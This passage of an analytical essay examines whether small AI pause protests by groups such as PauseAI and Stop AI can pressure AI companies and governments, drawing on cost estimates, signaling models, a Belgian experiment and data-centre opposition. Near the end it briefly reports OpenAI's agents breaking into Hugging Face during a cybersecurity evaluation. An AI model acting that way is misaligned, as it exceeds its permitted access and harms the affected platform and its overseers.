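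The cost of policing is more definite. On the day of Anthropic's listing, officers arrested four people and then formed a wall in front of the doors. If 30 officers spent five hours there at $120 an hour each, the city paid $18,000. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reports that police made the arrests at the request of the building's owner and gave the protesters citations. Even if San Francisco got tired of paying for this, it has no power to pause AI development, and it would be more likely to bring heavier charges against the protesters than to take up their cause.

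The protesters themselves suffer most. Kaufmyn was detained for a time and Reichstadter went without food for 30 days, while the companies kept working. Such sacrifices may convince others that the protesters are sincere, but they don't give a company a financial reason to concede.

### What this could buy

Suppose a company fears that Stop AI will block its doors every week for a year. At $90,000 per blockade, the loss from escalation (L in the decision rule) would be about $4.7 million. If making a concession rather than ignoring the movement would cut the chance of this from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, the company should be willing to pay up to about $470,000 for that concession.

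| Concession | Assumed cost | Worth making to save $470,000? |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting with two executives | $20,000 | Yes |
| A detailed public document on safety plans | $200,000 | Yes |
| A pause of several months | $5 billion | No |

A pause would cost the company $5 billion if it could keep selling its existing products but lost a tenth of a year's revenue to competitors. The true cost could be much higher or lower. But even if the weekly blockades were certain to happen and a pause were certain to prevent them, the company would be spending $5 billion to save $4.7 million. A pause would have to cost about a thousand times less for the blockades alone to justify it.

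The assumption that a concession would halve the risk is also generous. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, so its members are unlikely to stop protesting because an executive met them, and even less likely to if the executive met PauseAI instead. If a concession lowered the chance of weekly blockades only from 20 to 19 per cent, it would save the company an expected $47,000, which would pay for the meeting but not the document.

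The company can also take the easier option of leaving the matter to the building's owner and the police. Police cleared the doors on 19 November by making four arrests. Meeting with the people who blocked the entrance might also set a precedent. Given these numbers, the threat explanation predicts at most that Stop AI's blockades might get PauseAI a meeting.

Meetings require so little of people in power that they may agree to them without being under any pressure. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a conference that PauseAI held there in February, and PauseAI didn't need a blockade to get them to come. So if a company meets PauseAI after a blockade, the meeting alone won't show that the blockade caused it.

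Some protesters have made demands that would be much easier for companies to meet than a pause. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a PauseAI protest against Google DeepMind for releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without honouring its earlier commitments. A company can keep such commitments without giving up its main business, so protests might win this kind of demand even when they do the company very little harm.

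Trazzi's demand during his hunger strike also seemed to require little of DeepMind. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Hassabis could have said this without giving anything up until his competitors agreed, but DeepMind didn't respond to Trazzi. Reichstadter, by contrast, demanded that Amodei stop developing the technology altogether.

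The statement may have been riskier than it looked. Investors might have asked why Hassabis was discussing a halt, and Trazzi or somebody else could have returned with another demand. Hassabis also had little to gain from it, since the fast was not going to stop DeepMind's work.

Conditional promises do make a pause less expensive for each company, though. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reports that Zack Davis, a former software engineer at the protest on 14 November, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. If everyone stopped together, a company would lose fewer customers to competitors, so the pause would cost it less than the $5 billion in the example. It would still lose the money it expected to make from better models, which is far more than the protests cost it now.

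### What organisers say protests are for

PauseAI's leaders don't claim that their protests hurt companies. Da Rui and Fournes call the protests "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency". By constituency, they mean voters who care enough about AI's danger to remember it at an election.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians often believe what AI safety experts tell them but have no reason to act on it. An MEP who supports a pause has to use up political capital and oppose an industry her government is trying to attract. If she hears nothing about AI from voters, she turns to the subjects they do write about. Da Rui and Fournes say they saw this at the Brussels conference, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

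Bricmont's remark supports their account, but it is one politician's explanation to a friendly audience. Saying the public isn't ready is also politer than calling a proposal a bad idea, and PauseAI was using the story to raise money. Better evidence would be politicians changing their position after hearing from voters, especially if similar politicians who didn't hear from voters kept theirs.

A visible movement can also make it safer for people to say what they already think. Da Rui and Fournes compare this to choosing a restaurant for a date, where you get less blame for a bad choice if the place was crowded than if it was empty. They think politicians and senior professionals keep quiet about AI for a similar reason, and that a large movement would mean they weren't speaking up alone. Even without any threat, this could make it less risky for an MEP who already agrees to concede.

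To judge how strong a signal is, da Rui and Fournes use the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians notice a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. AI pause protests show these qualities unevenly. The hunger strikers showed extraordinary commitment, but there were three of them. PauseAI's email tool can attract far more people because it lets them write to a politician in under a minute. But such an email shows less commitment than a letter that took an evening to write, and politicians probably know this.

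Protests also give journalists pictures. Da Rui and Fournes say that the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian and other newspapers used photographs of people holding pause placards to illustrate articles about public concern over AI, and they hope readers will come to see a pause as the natural demand for anyone worried about AI. The photographs could plausibly make the demand more familiar, but they aren't evidence that readers agree with it.

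Trazzi's explanation of his hunger strike focused on company leaders more than voters. He thought that if enough of them publicly said they would stop together, it would lead to "global coordination around a pause". A protest could help by getting journalists to ask them whether they would. This would work only if the leaders already wanted a joint pause, or at least didn't mind being asked about one.

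Other protesters are more modest about what they have achieved so far. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November protest, told the crowd that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but there would be silence if it stopped.

### Are these groups a radical flank?

PauseAI doesn't think of itself as the radicals. Da Rui and Fournes use the activist Bill Moyer's view that a successful movement needs people in four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue onto the public agenda from the margins, and change agents organise the public. Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI as a change agent and leave the role of rebel to groups that draw on general hostility to AI. They acknowledge that most of their readers would probably call PauseAI a rebel because it holds protests.

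Da Rui and Fournes think PauseAI would lose credibility if people saw it as a rebel, so it has a practical reason to reject the label. But the label depends on how outsiders see a group, so PauseAI can't settle the question by describing itself differently. It looks moderate next to Stop AI but radical next to an organisation that lobbies only for better testing.

Some professional lobbyists also want a pause or a ban, so that demand doesn't set PauseAI apart either. Da Rui and Fournes count the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns about human extinction, among the reformers. In May 2026, MIRI published a draft international agreement on AI based on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its president, Nate Soares, joined the Washington protest on 14 November.

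If PauseAI is one of the moderates, the radical flank consists mainly of Stop AI and perhaps Pull the Plug. Under the threat explanation, PauseAI would benefit only if companies or officials made concessions to it to avoid trouble from those groups. But the groups cause little trouble, and companies or officials would have to believe that PauseAI could calm groups it has publicly criticised. PauseAI might still seem more reasonable beside the radicals. Da Rui and Fournes suggest something like this when they say that radical activists widen the range of ideas the public takes seriously.

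If PauseAI is the radical flank of the organisations that lobby for testing and reporting laws, the threat would come from voters who support it. A minister might pass a testing law to keep worried people from supporting a pause, which would be a preemptive concession to the moderates. Da Rui and Fournes say that the constituency they are building would help any serious safety policy, not just a pause, so a minister might reasonably hope to satisfy some of it with less than a pause. But if she passes the law simply because PauseAI's supporters asked for it, she is responding to voters rather than heading off radicals, and she might have done the same if no one had ever called PauseAI radical.

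## Could small AI protests signal costlier ones to come?

Whether elites concede preemptively depends on what they expect to lose later, so a protest that does them no harm today can still matter. For that, it would have to convince a minister or an executive that strikes, boycotts or lost votes are more likely than they had thought. In the decision rule, this would raise p0, the chance of escalation if they do nothing.

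### What a crowd tells a politician

Marching takes time and effort, so turnout gives politicians some idea of how much people care. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann modeled this mathematically in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993). In her model, some extremists protest regardless of what they privately know, because they want to push the leader their way. Many moderates stay at home because they don't much mind which policy wins. Only moderates who care enough to turn out give the leader useful information. The leader estimates how many extremists would have come anyway, subtracts them from the turnout, and changes policy if enough people are left.

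Suppose a minister expects 250 committed campaigners to march against AI whatever happens, and would change her policy if another 1,000 people joined them. She would do nothing after a march of 300, which includes only 50 additional people, but would change her policy after a march of 5,000, which includes 4,750.

An example with invented figures shows how much a march should change her expectations. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will lose her party many votes at the next election. She puts the chance of seeing a march of 300 people at 90 per cent if it will and 60 per cent if it won't, because dedicated people march either way. Seeing that march should raise her estimate only to about 14 per cent. If she puts the chance of a march of 50,000 at 30 per cent if AI will lose her party those votes and 1 per cent if it won't, seeing one should raise her estimate to about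 77 per cent. A small protest by known campaigners is a weak signal because she would probably have seen it anyway.

Protests that demand more of protesters aren't always more convincing. Hardly anyone except the most dedicated will go on hunger strike or risk arrest, and in Lohmann's model the leader discounts protest by such people. A politician would probably learn more from many ordinary people giving up a working day.

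In Lohmann's (1995) *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, a policymaker learns from people who abstain as well as from those who take part. If a march is no bigger after a summer of alarming news about AI than it was before, a minister could reasonably conclude that the issue is less of a political threat to her than she had feared.

A protest can also work by prompting an official to study the issue. Rasmusen (1993) models lobbying and protest that have this effect even though they carry no information themselves. In his model, this can backfire on the protesters and the public, especially when the issue is important and the politician is undecided. But an official who looked into AI after the Hugging Face break-in would at least find plenty of evidence that didn't come from PauseAI.

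### Leipzig and hidden opinions

Turnout can rise quickly once people see others protesting. In 1953, East Germany's government violently suppressed a revolt by 500,000 people, and the country had no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that people in Leipzig then demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September 1989. More than 300,000 came on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann studies 42 of the Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and interprets them as an informational cascade, in which each crowd revealed some of what people had privately known about the regime.

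The economist Timur Kuran offers a related explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), in which people hide what they want, a pretence he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards of publicly backing the stronger side against the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition grows, backing it becomes more rewarding, and people with milder objections to the government start to admit them. The government's keenest private supporters hold out longest.

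Suppose ten legislators all privately favour strict AI rules. One will say so publicly whatever the others do. Two will speak only after two colleagues have, and the other seven need three, four and so on up to nine. Only one person speaks, so the idea looks hopeless. Now suppose a march in her constituency persuades one of the two legislators who were waiting for two colleagues to speak after just one. She speaks, which is enough for the third legislator, then the fourth, and eventually all ten speak in favour, though none of them has changed their mind about AI.

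Kuran uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even people with strong reasons to foresee them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. In June, the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe with no wider appeal.

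Lohmann shows that a surprise of this kind doesn't need hidden opinions. In her example, ten people can overturn a policy if at least three of them act, but each loses something personally by acting. Each person's decision depends on what they expect the others to do, and three outcomes are stable, even though the people and their grievances are the same in each. In the first, nobody acts. In the second, each person acts with a probability of about 4 per cent, and the group has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of winning. In the third, each acts with a probability of about 28 per cent, and the group wins 57 per cent of the time.

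Small AI protests may not lead to costlier ones, since most movements that look fringe probably are. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that commentators who applied cascade theories to the Arab Spring missed important things. These theories are also much better at explaining a sudden uprising afterwards than at predicting which quiet movement is about to grow.

Kuran wrote about governments that people feared, but in the magazine Persuasion he also applies the idea to surprises in democracies, such as Brexit and Donald Trump's election. Voters in Britain or America have little reason to hide a dislike of AI, and many express it openly. People in parliaments and AI companies are more likely to hide their opinions, because speaking up can harm their careers. If a cascade happens, it may start among them, with the protests as a minor cause.

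### What moved Belgian politicians

In *Demonstrating Power*, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) tested how politicians react to protests by showing television news reports to 269 elected politicians in Belgium, including 12 ministers. Each report lasted about a minute and covered an invented march for a clearer and more humane asylum system. Each politician watched two versions and rated them from 0 to 10.

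The versions differed in the four qualities that, according to Charles Tilly, impress people in power. The crowd was either about 500, "much less" than expected, or over 5,000, "more than expected" (numbers). The marchers either shared one message or had several (unity), and were either peaceful or broke shop windows (worthiness). They either had no further plans or had marched ten days earlier and would march again the next week (commitment).

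| Stronger version of | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the protesters | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Unity | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Worthiness | +0.03 (could be chance) | +0.38 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Commitment | +0.18 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) | +0.16 (could be chance) |

These effects are small. A protest that was strong in all four ways scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for one that was weak in all four. The politicians' own views mattered far more. The predicted gap in agreement between the politicians most and least inclined to sympathise was about six points. But Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that protests moved only those who already sympathised. They also think that asylum was a hard test, because politicians had already made up their minds about it, and that protests on newer issues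 may have more influence. If so, AI protests may have more influence too, since AI is a newer issue.

The results count somewhat against the threat explanation. The closest thing to a warning of trouble in the news reports was the promise of another march the next week, and it did little except make politicians more willing to discuss the protest with colleagues. Broken windows made them less sympathetic and no more willing to act. They seem to have responded mainly to how many people wanted the same thing. But this was a weak test of fear, since another march isn't very frightening. The experiment also recorded only what politicians said they would consider doing after seeing news clips. It can't show whether they would actually meet protesters, listen to them or promote their cause inside their own party, which Leuschner (2024) argues makes policy change more likely.

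The experiment also can't separate the effect of a crowd's size from the effect of beating expectations, because the reports changed both together. This matters for AI pause protests, which are small but have sometimes been bigger than people expected. According to Transformer, more than 300 people marched in London in February 2026, up from a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. That was rapid growth, though the crowd was still smaller than in the weak version of the Belgian march.

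Organisers can also make a crowd look smaller by setting a high target. Before a PauseAI demonstration in Prague at the end of August 2026, they said it would be good if at least 500 people came. According to Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*, a few dozen at most turned up. An earlier protest there had drawn eight people, so the turnout might have looked like progress without the target.

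Unity is a harder problem. At the February march, PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they had come with different worries, including safety, jobs, art and democracy, but all wanted AI to slow down. A broad coalition brings more people, but politicians may find its demands unclear. Pull the Plug, for example, wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, which is a different demand from a pause.

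It is also unclear whether protesters should state everything they want. In Gavious and Mizrahi's model, which also uses Leipzig as its example, politicians refuse organisers who openly demand radical change. Such change becomes possible in the model only when enough organisers ask for less than they want and politicians misjudge their aims. PauseAI instead states its largest demand first, because it believes a movement needs one clear request to rally around.

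### Is opposition to AI growing?

The best evidence of growth is the jump in PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups, from about 50 a week before the Hugging Face break-in to 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon resigned. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* repeats these figures from the Guardian, so it doesn't confirm them independently. The figures probably come from PauseAI itself.

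Even if these figures are exact, 681 people across 17 countries is an average of about 40 per country. If one in ten becomes a regular volunteer, that is about four per country. Signing up also takes almost no effort, so by Lohmann's reasoning it reveals less than turnout does.

Turnout hasn't kept pace with sign-ups. The San Francisco rally that Torrez covered drew only about two dozen people soon after the surge, but a different group organised it on a weekday morning, so it is a poor measure of turnout among PauseAI's new recruits. The November march in London, which PauseAI's British branch organised, is a fairer test. It drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, as February's had. The crowd may have grown, but it didn't grow fourteenfold, as sign-ups briefly had.

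PauseAI would answer that a movement has to be ready before its moment comes. Da Rui and Fournes use the phrase "moment of the whirlwind", from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, for a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual base. They argue that only an organised movement can use such a surge. September looked a little like one, but it produced many sign-ups and few marchers. This suggests that PauseAI wasn't yet able to use it, or that most of the new people were less worried than they had felt that week.

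Polls show wide dislike of AI but much less fear of extinction. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cited in the spring of 2026, voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Most Americans also support government rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. This finding is easier to believe because a group working on AI safety would presumably have preferred a different result.

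All of this predates the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning, so fear of extinction may have risen since. According to Formosa Deportiva, Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told the Guardian that handing out leaflets outside Brixton tube station had become easier than ever. He said the people who stopped mostly wanted to talk about schools and sloppy office work. Younger people were more likely to mention AI killing everyone.

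Politicians care much less about what voters think of an issue than about how much priority they give it. A voter can dislike AI, want it regulated and still vote on prices or immigration. Lohmann warns that people give up nothing by answering a survey, and that their answers change with the wording and order of the questions. The most useful poll would ask people which issue decided their vote, without first mentioning AI.

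The American elections of November 2026 don't settle this either. Democrats will lead Congress next year, and Africanews' *US* predicts that Anthropic will face tougher scrutiny as a result. But Democrats may have won for reasons unrelated to AI. To show that AI influenced votes, researchers would need to find that candidates who campaigned for strict AI rules did better than similar candidates who didn't, or that many voters gave AI as the reason for their vote.

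The industry's spending is better evidence that it takes voters seriously. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, about 125 times what PauseAI has spent since 2023. Donors may want to win favourable laws as well as prevent strict ones, but they would have little reason to spend so much if they thought elections couldn't hurt them.

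### Boycotts, strikes and other peaceful pressure

A small protest is more convincing as a warning if elites can see what might follow it. Transformer's article argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies.

**Boycotts.** A boycott would cost the company sales. If a million people cancelled subscriptions costing $20 a month, the company would lose $240 million over a year, about 50 times the cost of the weekly blockades in the earlier example. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is less than two days' sales. About 21 million people would have to cancel for a year to match the $5 billion that we assumed a pause would cost.

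Boycotts are hard to measure from outside. QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to give up ChatGPT, can count pledges but not cancelled subscriptions, and many people who pledge may never have paid for one. Only OpenAI knows how many paying customers left, and even it may not know why. An inflated count might impress journalists, but it can't frighten a company that can check its own records. Many who leave may also switch to another chatbot, which hurts OpenAI without slowing AI development.

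**Votes.** Lost votes would hurt politicians first, and companies later if a new law restricted them. In a constituency that a party won by 2,000 votes, just over 1,000 people switching to the runner-up would change the result. A few thousand committed voters could therefore give a pause movement influence, but only if they lived in closely contested constituencies, and PauseAI's supporters are spread over many countries. Some lobbying groups without this electoral strength have still persuaded politicians. ControlAI, which campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, says more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support its calls, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. If so, some politicians will agree without being threatened, though signing up to a general call for safeguards carries little political risk.

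A strike by AI researchers is the peaceful tactic that comes closest to matching the cost of a pause, because it would be a small pause. The company could keep selling existing products, but work on the next model would stop. If a halt of several months would cost a company $5 billion, one month could cost it hundreds of millions. The researchers would lose pay and perhaps their jobs. Those who object most strongly have tended to resign, as Coxon did. The company then loses their skills, but fewer people who might strike remain inside. Coxon's resignation did bring in more volunteers than any protest has, perhaps because a well-informed person giving up a good job is a much stronger signal than a placard. Outside the companies, October's "Freeze AI Now" walkout brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI.

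**Lawsuits.** The companies would pay legal fees, damages or both. Writers and publishers have sued over copyright, and they can show a court what they have lost. People who fear a future catastrophe generally can't, so lawsuits are a poor fit for pause groups unless AI has already harmed someone. One advantage for a company that wants peace is that a settlement is enforceable, so the people who sued can't take the money and keep suing over the same thing.

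Investor pressure would cost shareholders and executives money by lowering the share price. A 1 per cent fall would take $17 billion off Anthropic's value at the lower of its reported valuations. Public shareholders can now press Anthropic, while OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Africanews. But most people who bought Anthropic's shares presumably want it to grow.

No pause group is known to have organised a boycott or strike large enough for a big AI company to notice in its accounts. These groups have mostly relied on marches, emails and meetings. An executive who sees 300 people marching therefore has no such precedent for judging what they might do next.

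A larger movement would probably need people who care about issues other than extinction. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, while jobs, surveillance and children might. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht objects that a movement about everything may end up dropping extinction risk. The threat explanation adds another reason to worry. If most of the people boycotting or striking care about jobs, a company or government can satisfy them with a concession on jobs, and the pause groups would have helped frighten elites into granting someone else's demand.

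### Could pause groups keep their side of a bargain?

Elites also have to believe that a concession would reduce unrest. Pause groups could promise to call off their own marches and email campaigns and could praise a company that kept its commitments, but they could promise little about how anyone else would act.

A trade union knows who its members are, lets them vote on whether to strike, and can sign a contract that rules out strikes for a fixed period. PauseAI, by comparison, has an online server open to the public, and many supporters need only fill in a form to sign up. An agreement with PauseAI Global also wouldn't bind PauseAI US, the group closest to most of the companies.

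Strict rules don't solve this. According to Morgan, Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and set up their own group to pursue the civil resistance that PauseAI doesn't allow. Da Rui and Fournes add that PauseAI won't ally with groups whose tactics it expects to undermine its aims, so it has little influence over them now.

Suppose a million people cancelled in the example boycott, and one pause group had recruited a tenth of them. If the company made a deal with the group, and the group persuaded half of its recruits to come back, the company would recover $12 million a year. That would easily justify holding meetings or publishing a safety plan, but not pausing.

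PauseAI has some room to bargain, since da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. Stop AI has much less room because it wants a permanent ban.

The threat of losing votes is different, because politicians don't need anybody to restrain voters for them. If a minister fears that worried people will stop voting for her party, she can reassure them directly by passing a law, whether or not PauseAI approves. But another break-in by AI agents could alarm the same voters again, and no campaign group can promise her that there won't be one.

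## What concessions have AI companies and governments made, and under what pressure?

Pause groups can't promise that protests will stop, but US residents fighting data centres, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI models, have already cost AI companies a great deal. Companies have responded with money and promises, and some governors have paused approvals. The developers of the most capable models have also stopped some of their own work and signed voluntary agreements. To judge whether fear of radicals explains any of this, we need to know what companies and governments granted, who received it, what they were trying to avoid, and whether they gave that reason themselves or outsiders inferred it.

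### What opponents of data centres have stopped

In February 2026, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80, to oppose a plan for a small data centre. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that less than two weeks after the plan became public, the council voted unanimously to rule out data centres on the site and restore a planned park.

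About as many people marched against AI in London that month, but they won nothing comparable. New Brunswick's councillors could grant the whole demand that evening with little sacrifice, and the people in the room could vote them out. PauseAI wants a treaty, which no British official could have granted alone.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counts the data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It counted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June 2026, according to Bass (2026), in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*. This was down sharply from a record of at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 by March, but has since risen only to 843, according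 to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

These totals include both projects that opponents stopped and projects they only slowed. Data Center Watch describes its method in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, whose count ran to March 2025. Its researchers look for cases in local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. They count a project as blocked if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition, and as delayed if lawsuits, longer reviews or temporary refusals disrupt its timetable while the developer continues to pursue it. In both cases, the total includes the project's full value.

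One Arizona project accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion in blocked projects in that count. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby in August, this time with the mayor's support. So a "blocked" project may just be moved nearby. Data Center Watch also cautions that power supplies, infrastructure and market conditions cause delays, as well as opposition.

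A separate and more recent count, by Relae, includes only cancellations. Relae found that community pushback stopped 16 American data center projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments refused seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five.

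Delay is expensive even if most of these projects eventually go ahead somewhere. If a year's delay costs a developer a tenth of a project's value, delaying $68 billion of projects for a year would cost $6.8 billion. That is more than a thousand times our estimate of $4.7 million for a year of weekly blockades at an AI company's front door. The tenth is a guess and may be too high, since developers spend relatively little before they have a permit, but even a hundredth of the $6.8 billion would be more than our estimate for the blockades.

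Most of these opponents aren't asking for a pause in AI development. They worry about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and green space, and many would presumably be content if the data centre were built in another county.

### Paying for the power

In January 2026, Microsoft promised to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the electricity and grid equipment that its data centres need. It also promised to use less water, train local workers and add to local tax revenue. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company wrote that asking the public to pay more for AI's electricity would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic". It added that even supportive communities would question data centres if companies didn't deal with these concerns.

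In that statement, Microsoft admitted that it was trying to avoid losing consent. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) similarly called the pledge an attempt to head off customers' anger, and added that it wasn't clear how Microsoft would achieve its goals. According to the Associated Press' *Microsoft’s Brad Smith pushes Big Tech to ‘pay our way’* (2026), developers' defeats at local boards had alarmed the industry and led it to offer communities more money. Amazon, for example, agreed to pay the city of Hobart, Indiana, $10 million for issuing two building permits and another $175 million as the project reached milestones.

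So Microsoft's pledge was both a response to the permits that developers had already lost and an attempt to avoid losing more. Microsoft agreed to pay for power, which the more moderate critics wanted, but it refused to stop building. The environmental group Clean Wisconsin wanted the state to stop approving data centres until it had a plan to regulate them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Associated Press that he supported a state electricity plan but that his company's project shouldn't pause to wait for one.

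Companies had reasons to pay besides fear of opponents. Latitude Media (2026) points out that the largest companies were struggling to find enough power and local support, and that President Trump needed electricity bills to fall because he had promised they would. Funding new power stations gets a company electricity sooner and pleases the president, so companies might have paid even if no opponents had come to council meetings.

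Other companies followed in March. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI as signatories of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to supply or pay for enough new power generation to meet their data centres' needs, and to pay for the grid upgrades. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* (2026), by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the approach as industry self-commitment in place of new legal mandates.

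The pledge did not remove the demand for a law, if that was what the companies hoped. In July, a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill requiring regulators to make large data centre customers pay for their own grid upgrades, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The pledge may have made the bill easier for both parties to support, because the companies had already accepted its principle.

Voluntary promises don't settle the matter, partly because outsiders can't check them. Developers often negotiate confidential power deals with utilities, so customers may never learn whether a data centre is paying its full costs. But Levy and Huamani (2026), in *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money*, report that by October Amazon, Microsoft and Google had stopped requiring local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. A Google executive wouldn't call the resistance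 a "backlash", preferring "community questions".

OpenAI published its own promises on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. It said it would pay for its data centres' electricity, largely stop using non-disclosure agreements and publish data on noise, water and energy. It also offered money for local services, such as free school lunches (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections*). OpenAI told Bass that it had worked on the plan for months and would have announced it whatever the result. That is believable, since such a document takes time to write. But the company had also spent those months talking to candidates, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said of the vote that people "have to listen to and react to and respond to" it.

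*The great data centre slowdown has begun*, in The Straits Times, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, of which the industry won one. *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026) puts the tally at 43 to 1 against the industry. The companies still didn't offer to stop building, but they are paying more for permission to continue, as the title of *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026) suggests.

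### The pauses in New York and Texas

Governments have gone further than companies and granted some of what the radicals wanted. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data centre construction. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more.

In August, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on connecting data centres to the grid while the state audited the projects. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had made opposition to data centres central to her campaign and wanted a moratorium on building them. The pause looks like an attempt to take the issue away from her three months before an election. Abbott has not confirmed this, and Texas had a practical reason to check how much power developers were asking for.

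If the order was a preemptive concession, it failed, as Hinojosa won by 7 points. It also didn't quieten opponents in the city of Jefferson, whose council passed a resolution against data centres a few days after the order (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). The briefing cautions that there is little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres decides elections, so Abbott may have lost for other reasons, and he might have lost by more without the pause.

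A pause can also give moderates something to bargain with. Hinojosa has promised to keep the Texas pause until the legislature passes broader reforms, according to Dnews, a Greek news site summarising an Axios report. Companies that want to build in Texas now have a reason to accept rules on power and water, because accepting them could help end the pause. This is close to the threat explanation, but with the large difference that the governor controls the threat and can promise to end it, which no pause group can do.

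### Were the moderates rewarded?

In this fight, the radical flank wants bans or moratoriums, while the moderates want developers to pay their costs and disclose their plans. The companies' offers match the moderates' demands almost item by item, as we would expect if companies were making concessions to moderates to head off bans.

But the companies mostly gave these concessions to towns and electricity customers in general, and didn't ask any moderate organisation to call off its campaign. Microsoft's announcement did include an agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions on training construction workers, but unions are among the strongest supporters of data centres, according to Dnews. So Microsoft was strengthening an ally, which may work better than rewarding a moderate opponent that can't restrain hundreds of independent local groups.

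The promises, including the January pledges, haven't visibly calmed opponents. Cancellations more than doubled in the third quarter compared with a year earlier, though they might have risen faster without the promises.

Politicians didn't reliably side with moderates either. Associated Press' *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, dropped his opposition to a moratorium after his Republican opponent attacked him over it. After winning, he said he was considering measures that moderates demand, including disclosure of water and energy use, community consent and protection from higher bills. He may still seek a moratorium, but supporters who voted for one have reason to watch whether he does.

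Of the 34 governors whose victories the Associated Press had called, 32 support stronger regulation and 12 support bans or moratoriums. Radicals may have made regulation look like a sensible middle position, as the contrast explanation holds. Most governors may instead have chosen the mildest policy that will satisfy voters, three-quarters of whom don't want a data centre near them, according to an ABC News poll reported by Zahn.

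### Why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training

Developers of the most capable models may have made a different kind of concession. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

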